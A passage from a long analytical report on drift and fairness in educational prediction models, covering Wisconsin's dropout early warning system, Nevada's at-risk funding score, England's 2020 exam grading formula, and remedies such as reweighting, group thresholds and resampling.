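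This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that covariate shift hardly mattered, but the two studies compared it with different things. Deho and colleagues compared it with changes in how many students passed, while Yao and colleagues compared it with changes in how students' records relate to their results.

The second Australian study, *Is it Still Fair?* (Deho, Bewong and colleagues, 2024), found no such proportion. It compared four standard models with seven methods designed to make models fairer. Two of its five datasets came from compulsory science and technology courses at a large Australian university, with 1,427 and 1,246 students between 2015 and 2020. The models used activity on the course platform to predict who would pass, and the researchers compared groups by citizenship. They trained the models on the earliest years and tested them on later pre-pandemic years and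 on 2020.

In one course, the difference in drift between the groups rose from 0.15 before the pandemic to 0.20 in 2020, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet for one of the fairness methods, the gap in equalized odds fell from 0.07 to 0.05. The difference in overall error rates went from 6 points in one group's favor to 7 points in the other's. In the second course, judged by the share of each group predicted to pass, the method that had been least fair in the earlier periods became the fairest in 2020. None of the seven methods stayed both fair and accurate across all datasets and measures.

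Deho and colleagues show convincingly that fairness can change over time, but less convincingly that drift and unfairness are unrelated. Each dataset had only two later periods, too few to establish a relation or rule one out. The first course had about 240 students a year, so a change from 0.07 to 0.05 could easily be due to chance. They also assumed that the relation between activity and results stayed the same, even in 2020. If the pandemic changed that relation, concept shift may have caused some of the unfairness that they compared with covariate drift.

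The researchers found that unfairness tended to be high when the most important features drifted a lot and unequally. In the first course, these features included the date of a student's last login and quiz activity. In a bank fraud dataset, where the important features hardly changed, the models remained reasonably fair. A college should therefore focus on drift in the features its model relies on most, because an average over all features could hide a large change in an important one.

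### Borrowing a model from another university

A college with few student records may have to use a model built elsewhere. Companies such as Civitas and Starfish sell dropout prediction software without publishing how it works, which makes it hard for a college to check whether the models suit its students.

The best evidence that models can work at universities other than the one where they were trained comes from Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*. Four public US universities, which together enroll over 200,000 students a year, trained models on their own students' data to predict which first-year students would drop out. They shared the models but not the data. For each university, the researchers combined the predictions of the other universities' models by voting. At all four, this worked about as well as the university's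 own model.

Gardner and colleagues found that models borrowed from other universities made predictions no less fair than those of a university's own model. They compared AUC between groups defined by combinations of traits such as race and sex, which revealed gaps that comparisons by a single trait had hidden. The gaps were no larger with the borrowed models. Combining a university's own model with the borrowed ones brought no further benefit.

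All four universities had similar data, partly because federal law requires them to report the same things, but the researchers still needed a year to agree on common definitions and convert the records. A college that feeds its own files into a borrowed model without this work might get much worse predictions. A model from universities where 5% of students drop out could also greatly understate the risk at a college where 25% do, so the college would at least have to choose its own threshold for flagging students.

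Gardner and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which models worked less well on new groups of students. Jayaprakash and colleagues trained a model at one college, where it found 85% of at-risk students. At four partner institutions, it found between 61% and 84%, with an average of 75%. Ocumpaugh and colleagues found that models for detecting students' emotions in tutoring software worked poorly when trained on one student population and used on another, especially on rural students. Li and colleagues found that models of academic achievement trained on US students did much worse in less developed countries.

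The difference may be partly due to using several models, since the peculiarities of one university tend to cancel out when the models vote. But the four universities were also much more alike than the United States and a poor country are.

### From the classroom to online courses

The pandemic suddenly changed how students learned, but its effect on predictions is hard to isolate. Leelaluk and colleagues studied a programming course at Kyushu University that was taught in a classroom in 2019 and online from 2020 to 2022, with the same syllabus. The table shows how well their model, trained on the previous year's data, predicted three weeks into the course which students would get a C, D or F.

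| Training year | Test year | At risk in training year | At risk in test year | At-risk students found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (classroom) | 2020 (online) | 40% | 26% | 83% | 41% |
| 2020 (online) | 2021 (online) | 26% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| 2021 (online) | 2022 (online) | 35% | 55% | 40% | 67% |

Leelaluk and colleagues' results don't show that the move online made predictions much worse. On a score that combines the last two columns, their model did better on the first online year than on either later year, both after three weeks and after six. They nonetheless suggest that the change of setting hurt predictions, because other neural networks beat theirs when it was trained on the classroom year.

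Changes in the share of at-risk students explain the pattern at least as well. The model was first trained on data from a year in which 40% of students were at risk, so it flagged too many students when only 26% were. In the next two years, it was trained on classes with fewer at-risk students than the class it was tested on, and it missed more than half of the at-risk students in the tested class. But each class had only 50 to 62 students, so this is weak evidence for any explanation.

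The way the researchers measured activity may also have protected the model. Except for attendance and reports, they used each student's rank within the class, such as being in the top tenth for reading time. If everyone reads more in the electronic textbook because the course is online, the ranks stay the same. Ranks are a simple protection against changes that affect the whole class, but they can also hide the fact that everyone has stopped reading.

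Data on online activity also seem to go out of date faster than administrative records. Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov (2025), in *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success*, monitored the models that Siberian Federal University in Russia uses to predict which students will fail at least one course in a semester. One model used 115,635 records from 2018 to 2021, including earlier grades, age, type of funding and changes of program. It declined only slightly, remaining fairly stable, and regular retraining on newer data corrected most of the decline.

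The university's other models also used clicks and current scores from the online course platform, and they got significantly worse over time. In tests on the 2022 data they learned from, they had found over 99% of at-risk students. That figure was probably too high. The data contained a new record for each student every week, and if the same student's records were in both the training and test data, the models could partly recognize individuals. Choosing a simpler model and removing the features that had become misleading helped the most, but only a little.

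The same study shows that shift can happen within a single year. Most mathematics courses at the university take place in the fall and most internships in the spring, and online activity differed so much between the semesters that the researchers trained a separate model for each.

### Knowledge-tracing models also age

Predictions in tutoring software can also become less accurate with later students. Lee and Heffernan (2025), in *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing*, trained several knowledge-tracing models on data from the ASSISTments platform and tested them on later school years, from 2019–20 to 2023–24. To make the years comparable, they drew ten samples of 50,000 assignments from each. Every model's AUC fell as the model aged. The AUC of a neural network that tracked individual exercises instead of skills fell the most, from about 0.95 to 0.77, and much of that drop came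 within a year of training.

A model that has learned how students answer particular exercises is likely to predict less accurately when the exercises or their order change. Lee and Heffernan reduced this problem by leaving out rarely assigned problem sets, but could not eliminate it.

The study concludes that more complex models decline faster. This is true of the model that declined most, but the paper is inconsistent about which declined least. The text names Bayesian knowledge tracing, while the description of the graph names two other models, one of them a neural network. The oldest models were also all trained on data from 2019–20, when the pandemic interrupted the school year. The study doesn't compare groups of students, so it is unclear whether the aging of a tutor's model harms weak and strong students equally.

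### What can a school monitor before it knows the results?

A school can compare new students' records with old ones as soon as the students enroll. One common measure is the Population Stability Index, which comes from credit scoring. It sorts students into bins by a feature or by predicted risk and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over all the bins. In the label-shift example, the flagged share rises from 17% to 31% and the unflagged share falls from 83% to 69%, so the index is 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift. The failure rate has tripled, but the index barely leaves the stable range. More bins might give a clearer signal.

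It also helps to know how much the index varies in ordinary years. In *Explainable Learning Analytics*, Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues (2024) compared three years of a fall accounting course in Belgium, two before the pandemic and one during it. The change between the first two years gives a baseline for judging the change to the third. A school should calculate the index for each group and check for technical causes before educational ones, because a new course platform that counts clicks differently can look like a change in how students study.

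If a school has good reason to believe that only the failure rate has changed, it can estimate the new rate from the share of students flagged:

π = (share flagged − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

With 31% flagged, this gives (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 30%. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, under their assumption, a school can estimate the fairness gaps in the same way from old results and the new students' records.

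The estimate depends on the assumption. Suppose instead that the school flags 31% because it admitted more students with weak records, and that flagged and unflagged students are each as likely to fail as before. Then 47% of the flagged students and 2.4% of the rest will fail, about 16% in all. With 31% of students flagged, the failure rate could therefore be 30% or 16%, and an advisor can't tell which from the flags alone.

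Under covariate shift, a school can estimate its model's accuracy on new students by measuring its accuracy on each kind of earlier student, then averaging these rates, weighted by each kind's share of the new group. If the model was correct for 90% of younger students and 70% of older ones, a college with equal numbers of each should expect 80% accuracy.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this idea to data where earlier decisions left some outcomes unknown, and show on hospital records that their method comes closer to the true error than simpler ones. A college has a similar gap in its data if it knows exam results only for students it allowed to sit the exam. The method works only if, for each kind of new student, there are similar earlier students whose outcomes are known. It also requires that students with the same record have the same chance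 of a given outcome, whether or not their outcome is known and whether they belong to the old population or the new one. Ulichney and Coston point out that the available data can't directly confirm either of these last two conditions.

Concept shift is therefore the hardest to detect in time, and it can do the most damage. When the department in the earlier example raised its pass mark, the students' records didn't change, and the school still flagged 15% of students. The Population Stability Index would have been zero, while the share of failing students the school missed rose from 40% to 62%.

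Staff may know about such a change even though it doesn't show in the data, so whoever runs the model should ask teachers each year whether exams, grading or teaching have changed. Midterm marks can give an early warning in a course if the midterm changed along with the final exam. Otherwise a school has to wait for the results and then check calibration and both error rates in each group. The wait is a few months for a course model but four years for a model like Wisconsin's, which predicts at the end of eighth grade who will graduate.

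## What happened when public authorities acted on predictions?

Wisconsin used predictions to direct help to students, Nevada used them to distribute school funding, and England used a statistical method to set exam grades in 2020. The harm was clearest in England, where the calculated grade was the student's result, and the government dropped the method within four days. Nevada no longer counts most low-income students as at risk, but the state's review didn't test whether the new score identifies the right students. Wisconsin's predictions ranked students fairly well but put White students ahead of equally at-risk classmates, and it is uncertain whether the warnings helped or hurt anyone.

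### Wisconsin's warning labels

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. About 90% of the state's students graduated on time, one of the highest rates in the US, but the racial gap was also among the widest. In 2019–20, over 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. The system estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time from over 40 inputs, including test scores, race, family income and the share of non-White students in the grade. The eighth-grade model was trained on data from students who had been in that grade five to nine years earlier.

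The system showed schools each student's estimate as a colored label. To choose the color, it added and subtracted a margin of error, nearly always about 3 points. The label was red, for high risk, if the estimate was below the cutoff of 78.5 even after adding the margin, and green, for low risk, if it was above the cutoff even after subtracting the margin. The rest were yellow. About 11% of students were red and 6% yellow. The state advised schools to attend to red students first, and counselors mainly used the labels to sort new ninth-graders.

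Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of students labeled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled yellow and just under 70% of those labeled red. These figures imply that about half of the students who didn't graduate on time had been labeled red and over a third had been labeled green.

The state defended the system as a way to get help to students early. In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, it said it used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present".

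### A 42-point gap in false alarms

The best-known criticism of the system is that its false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students. The state's Department of Public Instruction calculated this figure in an internal review in 2021. The Markup (2023), a news outlet that investigates technology, obtained a presentation of the results through a public records request and published the figure.

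Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite bias. Among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating on time, White students scored about 35 out of 100 and non-White students about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have put White students ahead of equally at-risk non-White classmates. It would also have put students without disabilities and those from better-off families ahead of classmates at equal risk.

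Both findings can hold at once. Suppose two groups have 1,000 students each, and every student has either a 95% or an 80% chance of graduating. Group A has 100 students with the 80% chance, and group B has 600. The system gives the students with the 80% chance a score of 35 in group A and 60 in group B, so it labels all of them high risk, and it labels nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
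| Labeled high risk | 100 | 600 |
| Labeled high risk but graduate | 80 | 480 |
| All graduates | 935 | 860 |
| Share of graduates labeled high risk | 9% | 56% |

Graduates in group B are six times as likely as those in group A to have been labeled high-risk. But if a counselor has time for only 100 students and starts with the lowest scores, all 100 will come from group A, even though group B gets most of the high-risk labels. Virginia's community colleges had a similar combination of errors.

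This explanation assumes that the state's false alarm rate was the share of graduates whom the system had labeled high risk. The Markup described it as how often students predicted not to graduate did graduate, which could also mean the share of high-risk labels that were wrong. A 42-point gap in that share would be very hard to reconcile with Perdomo and colleagues' results, because non-White students graduated less often than White students with the same score. The two analyses also compared different groups, since the state's figure is for Black students and Perdomo and colleagues' non-White group includes Asian and Hispanic students as well.

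Perdomo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the system widened graduation gaps. The unequal errors are well documented, but nobody has shown how many students lost help because of them.

### Did the label help or discourage students?

Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 students whose scores were within 1 point of the line between yellow and red. They estimated that a red label raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to 12. At the line between green and yellow, the estimate was 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7.

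A five-point increase in the graduation rate would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect. The Markup reported that the researchers had looked for higher graduation rates among students labeled high risk and not found them. That overstates the result, because the estimate was positive but very uncertain.

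The uncertainty matters legally because race was one of the inputs. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told The Markup that a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropout may well be such an interest, but it is a weak justification for using a system that may not prevent any dropouts.

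Critics also fear that a label discourages students or lowers their teachers' expectations. The comparison at the cutoff measures the total effect of a red label, including any discouragement, so it is evidence against a large average harm to students near the cutoff. It can't rule out a smaller harm that was offset by extra help. It also doesn't measure the effect on students far below the cutoff, who may have been labeled red every year.

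Two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, published their own accounts. They had learned about the system from a reporter in the second half of their junior year. Newton thought the words "high risk" would discourage students who were already struggling. Townsend wanted the state to use the data to improve schools like the ones she had attended on Milwaukee's north side.

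Townsend also describes a counselor who wouldn't recommend her for college-level courses because her grades had slipped. Newton and her parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and she came to enjoy the courses. Her story is good evidence that an adult's low expectations can nearly keep a capable student out of a class. But the counselor went by her grades, and neither student says what label the system had given them. The students didn't know about the labels, so any effect on them would have come through staff who did.

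Townsend and Newton write that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. This can only be true of the high-risk (red) labels, since most students were labeled green and nearly all of those graduated. The red labels were still somewhat informative, because students who received them were about three times as likely as the average Wisconsin student to fail to graduate on time.

### What randomized trials found

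Two randomized trials have tested early warning systems in US schools. Perdomo and colleagues summarize one, in which the US Department of Education recruited 73 schools with about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states and assigned about half of the schools to use a system. After a year, slightly fewer students in those schools were chronically absent, but the systems had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grade averages. The trial's report, by Ann-Marie Faria and colleagues (2017), also found that fewer students failed a course. The other trial, by Martha Mac Iver and colleagues (2019), covered 41 schools over two years and had similar results.

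The two trials are stronger evidence than Montana's results, but they were too short to show whether more students graduated. Schools in the larger trial also had serious trouble putting the system into practice, so that trial's weak results may reflect what staff managed to do with the warnings more than the quality of the predictions. Neither trial isolated the effect of the label, because the schools received a package of data, training and advice.

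### Help for students or for schools?

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin didn't need individual scores to decide where to send help. They trained one model on everything known about a student, and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as school size, average test scores and local income. Of the 11% of students whom the first model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the same-sized group chosen by the second model.

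Suppose that some form of help raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 points, provided the chance isn't already above 95%. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in a grade, so 11% is 7,150 students. Helping them would produce about 358 more graduates whichever model was used to choose them, even though the individual model predicts better.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that help does as much for a student with a 90% chance as for one with a 40% chance. Individual scores would be useful if help works best for the students at greatest risk, but choosing by school could do better if help works best for those close to graduating, since the students it selects had better attendance and test scores. Wisconsin has no data that would show which students benefit most.

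Choosing by school also overlooks weak students in strong schools. About 10% of the students in the test were not chosen by school and district, even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff have more time for them. That is plausible, though the extra time won't help students if staff don't notice that they need it.

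Perdomo and colleagues' argument is strongest where dropout is concentrated. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and over 90% of the students at those five qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. Smaller classes or better buildings would reach every student at those schools without individual predictions. The researchers warn that this may not apply in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

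### Wisconsin takes the scores offline

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told school districts in a letter that it was pausing the system from October 12, along with a related one that predicted readiness for college and work. The department said it wanted to explore tools that meet the current needs of staff and students, and told schools to keep using local data to prevent dropout. The letter does not mention race or errors. The Markup had published its investigation that spring, and the timing suggests that the criticism influenced the decision. In August 2026 the department still listed the scores as unavailable and the system's future as under evaluation.

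### Why Nevada's at-risk count fell by three-quarters

Nevada tied funding to its predictions. Before 2023 it identified at-risk students mainly by family income, using eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch. According to the AI Incident Database, more than 270,000 students counted as at-risk under this measure in 2022, and a new predictive score reduced the number to under 65,000 in 2023–24.

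Nevada had a reasonable case for change. The Commission on School Funding (2024), which advises the state, called the lunch measure overly broad. In 2023–24, 82% of the state's students qualified for it, so it couldn't direct money to those who needed it most.

The new measure comes from Infinite Campus, which supplies schools with student-record software. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a review by the research organization WestEd for Nevada's funding commission, describes how it works. A machine-learning model uses roughly 70 facts about a student's academic performance, attendance, behavior, and home and economic circumstances to calculate a GRAD score, which predicts whether the student will graduate on time. Each October, the state counts students in the lowest fifth of scores as at risk. In fiscal year 2025, school districts received $3,294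 for each of these students on top of the basic amount of $9,414.

The law set the cutoff at the lowest fifth of students, so the figure of 65,000 doesn't measure how many needed help. A fifth of students will be in the lowest fifth however well or badly they are all doing, and a different cutoff would have produced a different number from the same scores. The number is smaller still because students who are learning English or receiving special education are funded through those categories instead. In testimony to the commission, Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group, cited a promotional video that presented as a key selling point that the cutoff could be "adjusted to meet the bandwidth", meaning the number of students the customer wanted to serve. The group concludes that the state designed the formula to reduce eligibility.

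In the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm to determine at-risk student*, commission chair Guy Hobbs defended the smaller group by pointing out that a larger one dilutes the money for each student. The Nevada Independent reported that the extra amount per student rose from about $300 to almost $3,000. Multiplied by the number of students, these amounts come to about $81 million before the change and $189 million after, so the total seems to have grown. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm*, which is very critical of the change, acknowledges that Nevada avoided cutting total at-risk funding in the first budget year.

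### Low-income students with good grades

Schools with many poor students who were doing reasonably well lost funding. A student from a poor family who attends regularly and gets good grades will often score above the cutoff, and the school then gets no at-risk money for that student. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a sharp drop in the number of students identified at an East Las Vegas charter school that serves many poor children.

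In Tanner and colleagues' figures for 2023–24, 42% of Nevada's students qualified automatically for free or cheaper meals because their families received certain kinds of public assistance. This applied to 74% of the students with scores in the lowest fifth, who counted as at risk, and 34% of the rest. Out of every 100 students, about 42 were therefore poor by this measure, and about 27 of them, nearly two-thirds, didn't count as at risk. Some of those 27 still brought their schools money as English learners or special education students.

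Whether the students were misjudged depends on what the money is for. If it is meant to prevent dropout, a poor student who will almost certainly graduate doesn't need it. New America argues that low-income students cost more to educate whether or not they are likely to drop out. A student may also be doing well because of a tutor or counselor the old funding paid for, and the score can't measure how that student would do without the help.

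The score also leaves out most of the weakest readers. Among students at the lowest of four levels on the state's English test, 39% counted as at risk, compared with 3% at the highest level. Neither figure proves an error, because a poor reader may graduate and a good one may drop out, but a school can't rely on the at-risk list to find everyone who needs help with reading.

### Nearly half leave the list within a year

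In 2022–23, Nevada's at-risk funding for 63,047 students depended on their GRAD scores. A year later, schools no longer received this funding for 47% of them. Tanner and colleagues compared this with what would have happened if Nevada had used automatic meal eligibility instead.

| Reason for leaving the list | GRAD score | Automatic meal eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| No longer met the measure | 27% | 12% |
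| Left Nevada's public schools | 17% | 14% |
| Moved to another funding category | 3% | 3% |
| All reasons (rounded) | 47% | 28% |

Almost as many students joined the list as left it, so the state total fell by less than 4%. Some districts had much larger changes. Washoe County's count of 5,057 at-risk students fell by 1,833, or 36%, which at $3,294 per student comes to about $6 million. Under automatic meal eligibility, the count would have fallen by 7%. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas and had 85% of the at-risk students, the count fell by only 49.

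Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* points out that students who improve can lose the support that helped them. The formula does create this problem, but the turnover alone doesn't show how often. Some students probably left the lowest fifth by chance, since students often do better after an unusually bad year, with or without help. Others may have left because someone else's score fell. Tanner and colleagues don't separate these causes.

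Volatile funding is a documented problem for school budgets. It is less certain how many students lost a tutor or counselor because of it, since the money goes to districts and schools, which can also spend it on other students.

### A review that assumed the score was accurate

In Tanner and colleagues' review, 46% of Black students were in the lowest fifth of Nevada's scores, compared with 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of White students and 4% of Asian students. This high rate could benefit Black students' schools, because a high-risk label usually brings money in Nevada, whereas in Wisconsin it might bring only stigma. If Nevada's score had the same fault as Wisconsin's and ranked White students as riskier than equally at-risk classmates, the share of Black students in the lowest fifth should have been even higher than 46%.

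The review doesn't compare the scores with who graduated, so readers can't tell from it whether the scores predict graduation accurately. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the score targets money more precisely than broad categories do, but only "assuming Infinite Campus's algorithm accurately identifies a student's risk of not graduating". They show that 60% of at-risk students scored at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of the others. This is weak support, because the score already uses academic performance, so one would expect at-risk students to do worse.

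Nevada could run a proper test fairly easily with its own records. It could take the October scores of all twelfth-graders, see who had graduated by the following summer, and check whether Black and White students with the same score graduated equally often. That would take less than a year, although a test for younger students would take longer. Publishing how the model weighs its inputs, as advocates have asked, would also help, but it wouldn't replace this test. Education finance researcher David Knight told Education Week (2024) that AI in funding formulas may create more complications than it resolves.

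The review also has some evidence on supporting whole schools. Nevada gives extra support to schools with its lowest rating, one star. In Clark County, students at schools just below the cutoff for a second star scored 0.33 standard deviations higher in math the next spring than students at schools just above it. At-risk students gained 0.20 in math, though this result passes only a lenient statistical test, and their gain of 0.08 in English could easily be due to chance. Statewide, the math gain wasn't clear even for students as a whole. Support for whole schools may reach at-risk students, but it seems to help them less than it helps their classmates.

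### Nevada's rule in 2026

The commission voted in March 2024 to remove the lowest-fifth rule from the law and let the State Board of Education decide every two years how many students qualify, but the rule was still in force more than two years later. The board's subcommittee considered four alternatives in August 2025, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2025). The alternatives would have identified about 10% to 20% of the 120,000 students who automatically qualified for free meals, or at most 24,000, far fewer than the score identifies. The members wanted stable and transparent funding but took no formal action. In October they were still debating what "lowest quintile" meant, according to the department's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025).

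Most other states still define at-risk students mainly by family poverty, according to minutes published by the Nevada Department of Education (2026). In February 2026 Nevada's Commission on School Funding supported letting a student count in more than one funding category, such as at-risk and English learner, on the condition that the state provide new money. The commission's *Minutes Summary* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $200 million. Its *Bill Draft Request* (2026), from May, lists the lowest-fifth rule among four possible topics for the one bill the commission may request for the 2027 legislative session. Enrollment is falling, and officials are working on ways to prevent sharp swings in the whole school budget, according to The Nevada Independent's *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (2026).

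### England's exam grades in 2020

England canceled its summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, replaced them with grades calculated by a statistical formula, not machine learning. Ofqual explained the formula in an interim report on August 13, the day students received their A-level results.

Teachers had given each student a predicted grade and had also ranked the students in each subject from best to worst. For larger classes, the formula ignored the predicted grades and used only the ranking. It started with the grades that the school's students had received in the subject in recent years, usually three for A-levels, and adjusted them for differences in earlier exam results:

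share of students getting a grade = past share + r × (q − p).

Here q is the share of this year's class expected to get that grade, given their earlier results and the national pattern, and p is the same estimate for the school's previous classes. The variable r is the share of this year's students whose earlier results were on record. The students at the top of the teacher's ranking got the highest grades available, and so on down the list.

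Suppose that no student at a school has recently received an A*, the top grade, in chemistry, although their earlier results typically gave them a 5% chance of one. This year's class has 20 students, 19 with a 5% chance and one with a 40% chance. The formula predicts 19 × 0.05 + 0.40 = 1.35 A* grades for this class and 20 × 0.05 = 1.00 for a typical class of the same size. It adds the difference, 0.35, to the school's past figure of zero. The result rounds down to zero, so the best student can't get an A*.

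A student who had ordinary results at 16 and had since become outstanding fared even worse, because the ranking was the only part of the formula that reflected the improvement. If a school's students had often failed a subject, the lowest-ranked could fail even when their teacher had expected everyone to pass. The formula pulled grades toward the school's past results, so the errors were most serious for students who were unusually strong or weak for their school.

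Ofqual made an exception for small classes. Students in classes of about five or fewer received the grades their teachers had predicted, and those in classes of up to about 15 received a mixture of the two methods. This made statistical sense because the past results of a handful of students are a poor guide to the next handful. But teachers' predictions were generous on average, and small classes are more common in private schools. The share of A-level grades that were A or A* rose from about 44% to 49% in private schools and from 20% to 22% in comprehensive schools, which don't select their pupils. Both shares rose by about a tenth in relative terms, so these figures alone don't prove that the exception favored private schools, but they made it hard to defend to a student at a large state college whose predicted A had become a C.

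Across England, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted, and only about 2% were higher. Ofqual argued that the predictions were too generous to use unadjusted. They would have made about 38% of grades an A or A*, compared with 25% in 2019, and would have rewarded students with the most optimistic teachers. Some reduction was therefore justified, but a formula can give A grades to the wrong students in a school even when it gets the number of A grades right.

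We can't know how many of the lowered grades were wrong, because students never sat the exams. Ofqual had tested the method on 2019 results, but it had no teacher rankings for that year, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. This made the test much easier than the real task, but the method still gave many students the wrong grade.

By the end of results day, some students had lost places at their chosen universities, and many protested. On August 17, the government and Ofqual let students keep the higher of their calculated grade and the grade their teacher had predicted. The same rule applied to GCSE results later that week. Students who had missed an offer could now meet it, though some courses were already full. Students whose teachers had been strict gained little and now had to compete with students whose teachers had been generous.

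## Which remedies work, and for whom?

Better information about students is the most dependable remedy, because it can reduce errors for weak and strong students in every group. Most other remedies only change whom a model misjudges. They often narrow the gap between groups on some measure, but sometimes by making predictions worse for the group that previously had better ones. Researchers have rarely measured a remedy's effects on the weakest and strongest students separately.

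### Reweighting 1,000 students

Reweighting makes some students count more than others in training, so that group and outcome look unrelated. Each student gets the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome).

Suppose a college has the records of 1,000 students. Group A has 800, of whom 10% failed, and group B has 200, of whom 40% failed. Each group then has 80 failing students, and the overall failure rate is 16%. A failing student in group B gets a weight of 0.4, which is group B's share of all students (0.2) times the overall failure rate (0.16), divided by the share of all students who are in group B and failed (0.08).

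| | Students | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, failed | 80 | 1.6 | 128 |
| Group A, passed | 720 | 0.93 | 672 |
| Group B, failed | 80 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Group B, passed | 120 | 1.4 | 168 |

After weighting, 16% of each group fails, so a model can no longer learn that students in group B fail more often. The weighting is meant to protect the students in group B who would pass.

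If the model's inputs reveal which group a student belongs to, the weights divide the predicted odds of failing by 3.5 in group B and multiply them by 1.7 in group A. Suppose an unweighted model correctly estimates each student's risk of failing as 70%, 40% or 5%, and the college flags every student whose predicted risk is 30% or more.

| Real risk | Group A | Risk after reweighting | Group B | Risk after reweighting |
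|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40, of whom 28 fail | 80% | 70, of whom 49 fail | 40% |
| 40% | 40, of whom 16 fail | 53% | 70, of whom 28 fail | 16% |
| 5% | 720, of whom 36 fail | 8% | 60, of whom 3 fail | 1.5% |

With reweighting, the college wrongly flags 18% of group B's passing students, down from 53%. But it also finds only 61% of the group's failing students, down from 96%. Nothing changes in group A, where the college still finds 55% of failing students. An auditor comparing the shares of failing students found in each group would see the gap shrink from 41 points to 6, although no failing student has gained help and 28 have lost it.

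If a flag kept students out of an honors class, the same change might be welcome, because 42 students who would pass are no longer kept out. Reweighting therefore suits decisions where a flag harms students much better than decisions where it gets them help.

If the inputs contain no information about a student's group, the weights have little effect. The three risks become 61%, 31% and 8% in both groups, and the college flags the same students as before. This may be one reason reweighting changed so little in the studies of MATHia and of college completion.

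### Different thresholds for different groups

A college could get the same result without retraining the model by flagging students in group A when their real risk reaches 20% and students in group B when theirs reaches 60%. Group-specific thresholds make the choice more visible than reweighting does, because anyone can see that a student in group B must be at three times the risk to get a tutor.

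Changing thresholds can also help find more struggling students in the group where the model misses them, but when the model has little information about that group, this means flagging many students who would pass. To find 96% of group A's failing students, the college would have to flag about 660 of the 720 students with a 5% risk, and only 33 of those flagged would fail. A college with few tutors will be tempted to close the gap by finding fewer failing students in group B instead.

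Some methods equalize one error rate across groups only by making predictions worse for the group with the better predictions. Calibrated equalized odds post-processing does this by randomly choosing students from that group and replacing their predictions with the group's average risk. Opoku and colleagues compared it with three other methods on their 25,690 Open University students, and it did worst. For age, local deprivation and disability, it lowered accuracy and left larger gaps between groups than the other methods did.

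### Copying students, or inventing them

Resampling changes the training data. A school can copy records of rare students, drop records of common ones, or use SMOTE to create synthetic records. SMOTE takes two similar students from the rare group and creates a record between them. From two failing students with attendance of 60% and 70%, it might create a record with 65%. Like giving existing records extra weight, this adds no examples of kinds of failure that were missing from the original data.

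Schools can balance the training data by outcome, by group or both. Balancing outcomes inflates the predicted risks unless someone corrects them afterward. Balancing groups could help if the model had not learned the smaller group's pattern. Cheng and colleagues tried balancing groups with their 215 students of Advanced Placement statistics in seven Indiana high schools. They used four kinds of model to predict who would score below 3 out of 5 on the final exam, first with background data only, then after the first review assignment, and again after the second.

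Before balancing, the models found on average 38%, 32% and 42% of the at-risk students at these three points. The researchers recommend acting after the first assignment, because predictions were fairest then and students could still get help. But a teacher who did so would have missed two-thirds of the at-risk students, which seems more serious than any difference between the groups.

Cheng and colleagues copied students who were neither White nor Asian until the groups were equal in size. This raised accuracy a lot, but it also significantly widened the gap between the shares of each group that the models flagged. The gain in accuracy probably isn't real, because they seem to have copied the students before splitting the data into training and test sets. About 25 students were copied until there were 190, so nearly every copy in the test set would have had a duplicate in the training set.

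They then set separate thresholds for the two groups. This narrowed the gap between the groups in the share of students flagged, and after the first assignment the gap in the share of at-risk students found was about 10 points. But the groups then differed more in how often flags were correct, as expected when failure rates differ. The significance tests compared the four models with one another, so they show that the models agreed but not that the result would hold for other students. A quarter of the original data is only 54 students, with about six in the smaller group.

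Rzepka, Fernsel and colleagues (2023), in *Unbias me!*, cite a 2022 study by Sha and colleagues in which oversampling made predictions more accurate for the minority without harming the majority. Rzepka and colleagues did not get this result in their own data. They also cite Baker and Hawn's advice to collect more real data instead of oversampling.

### Hiding the group in the inputs

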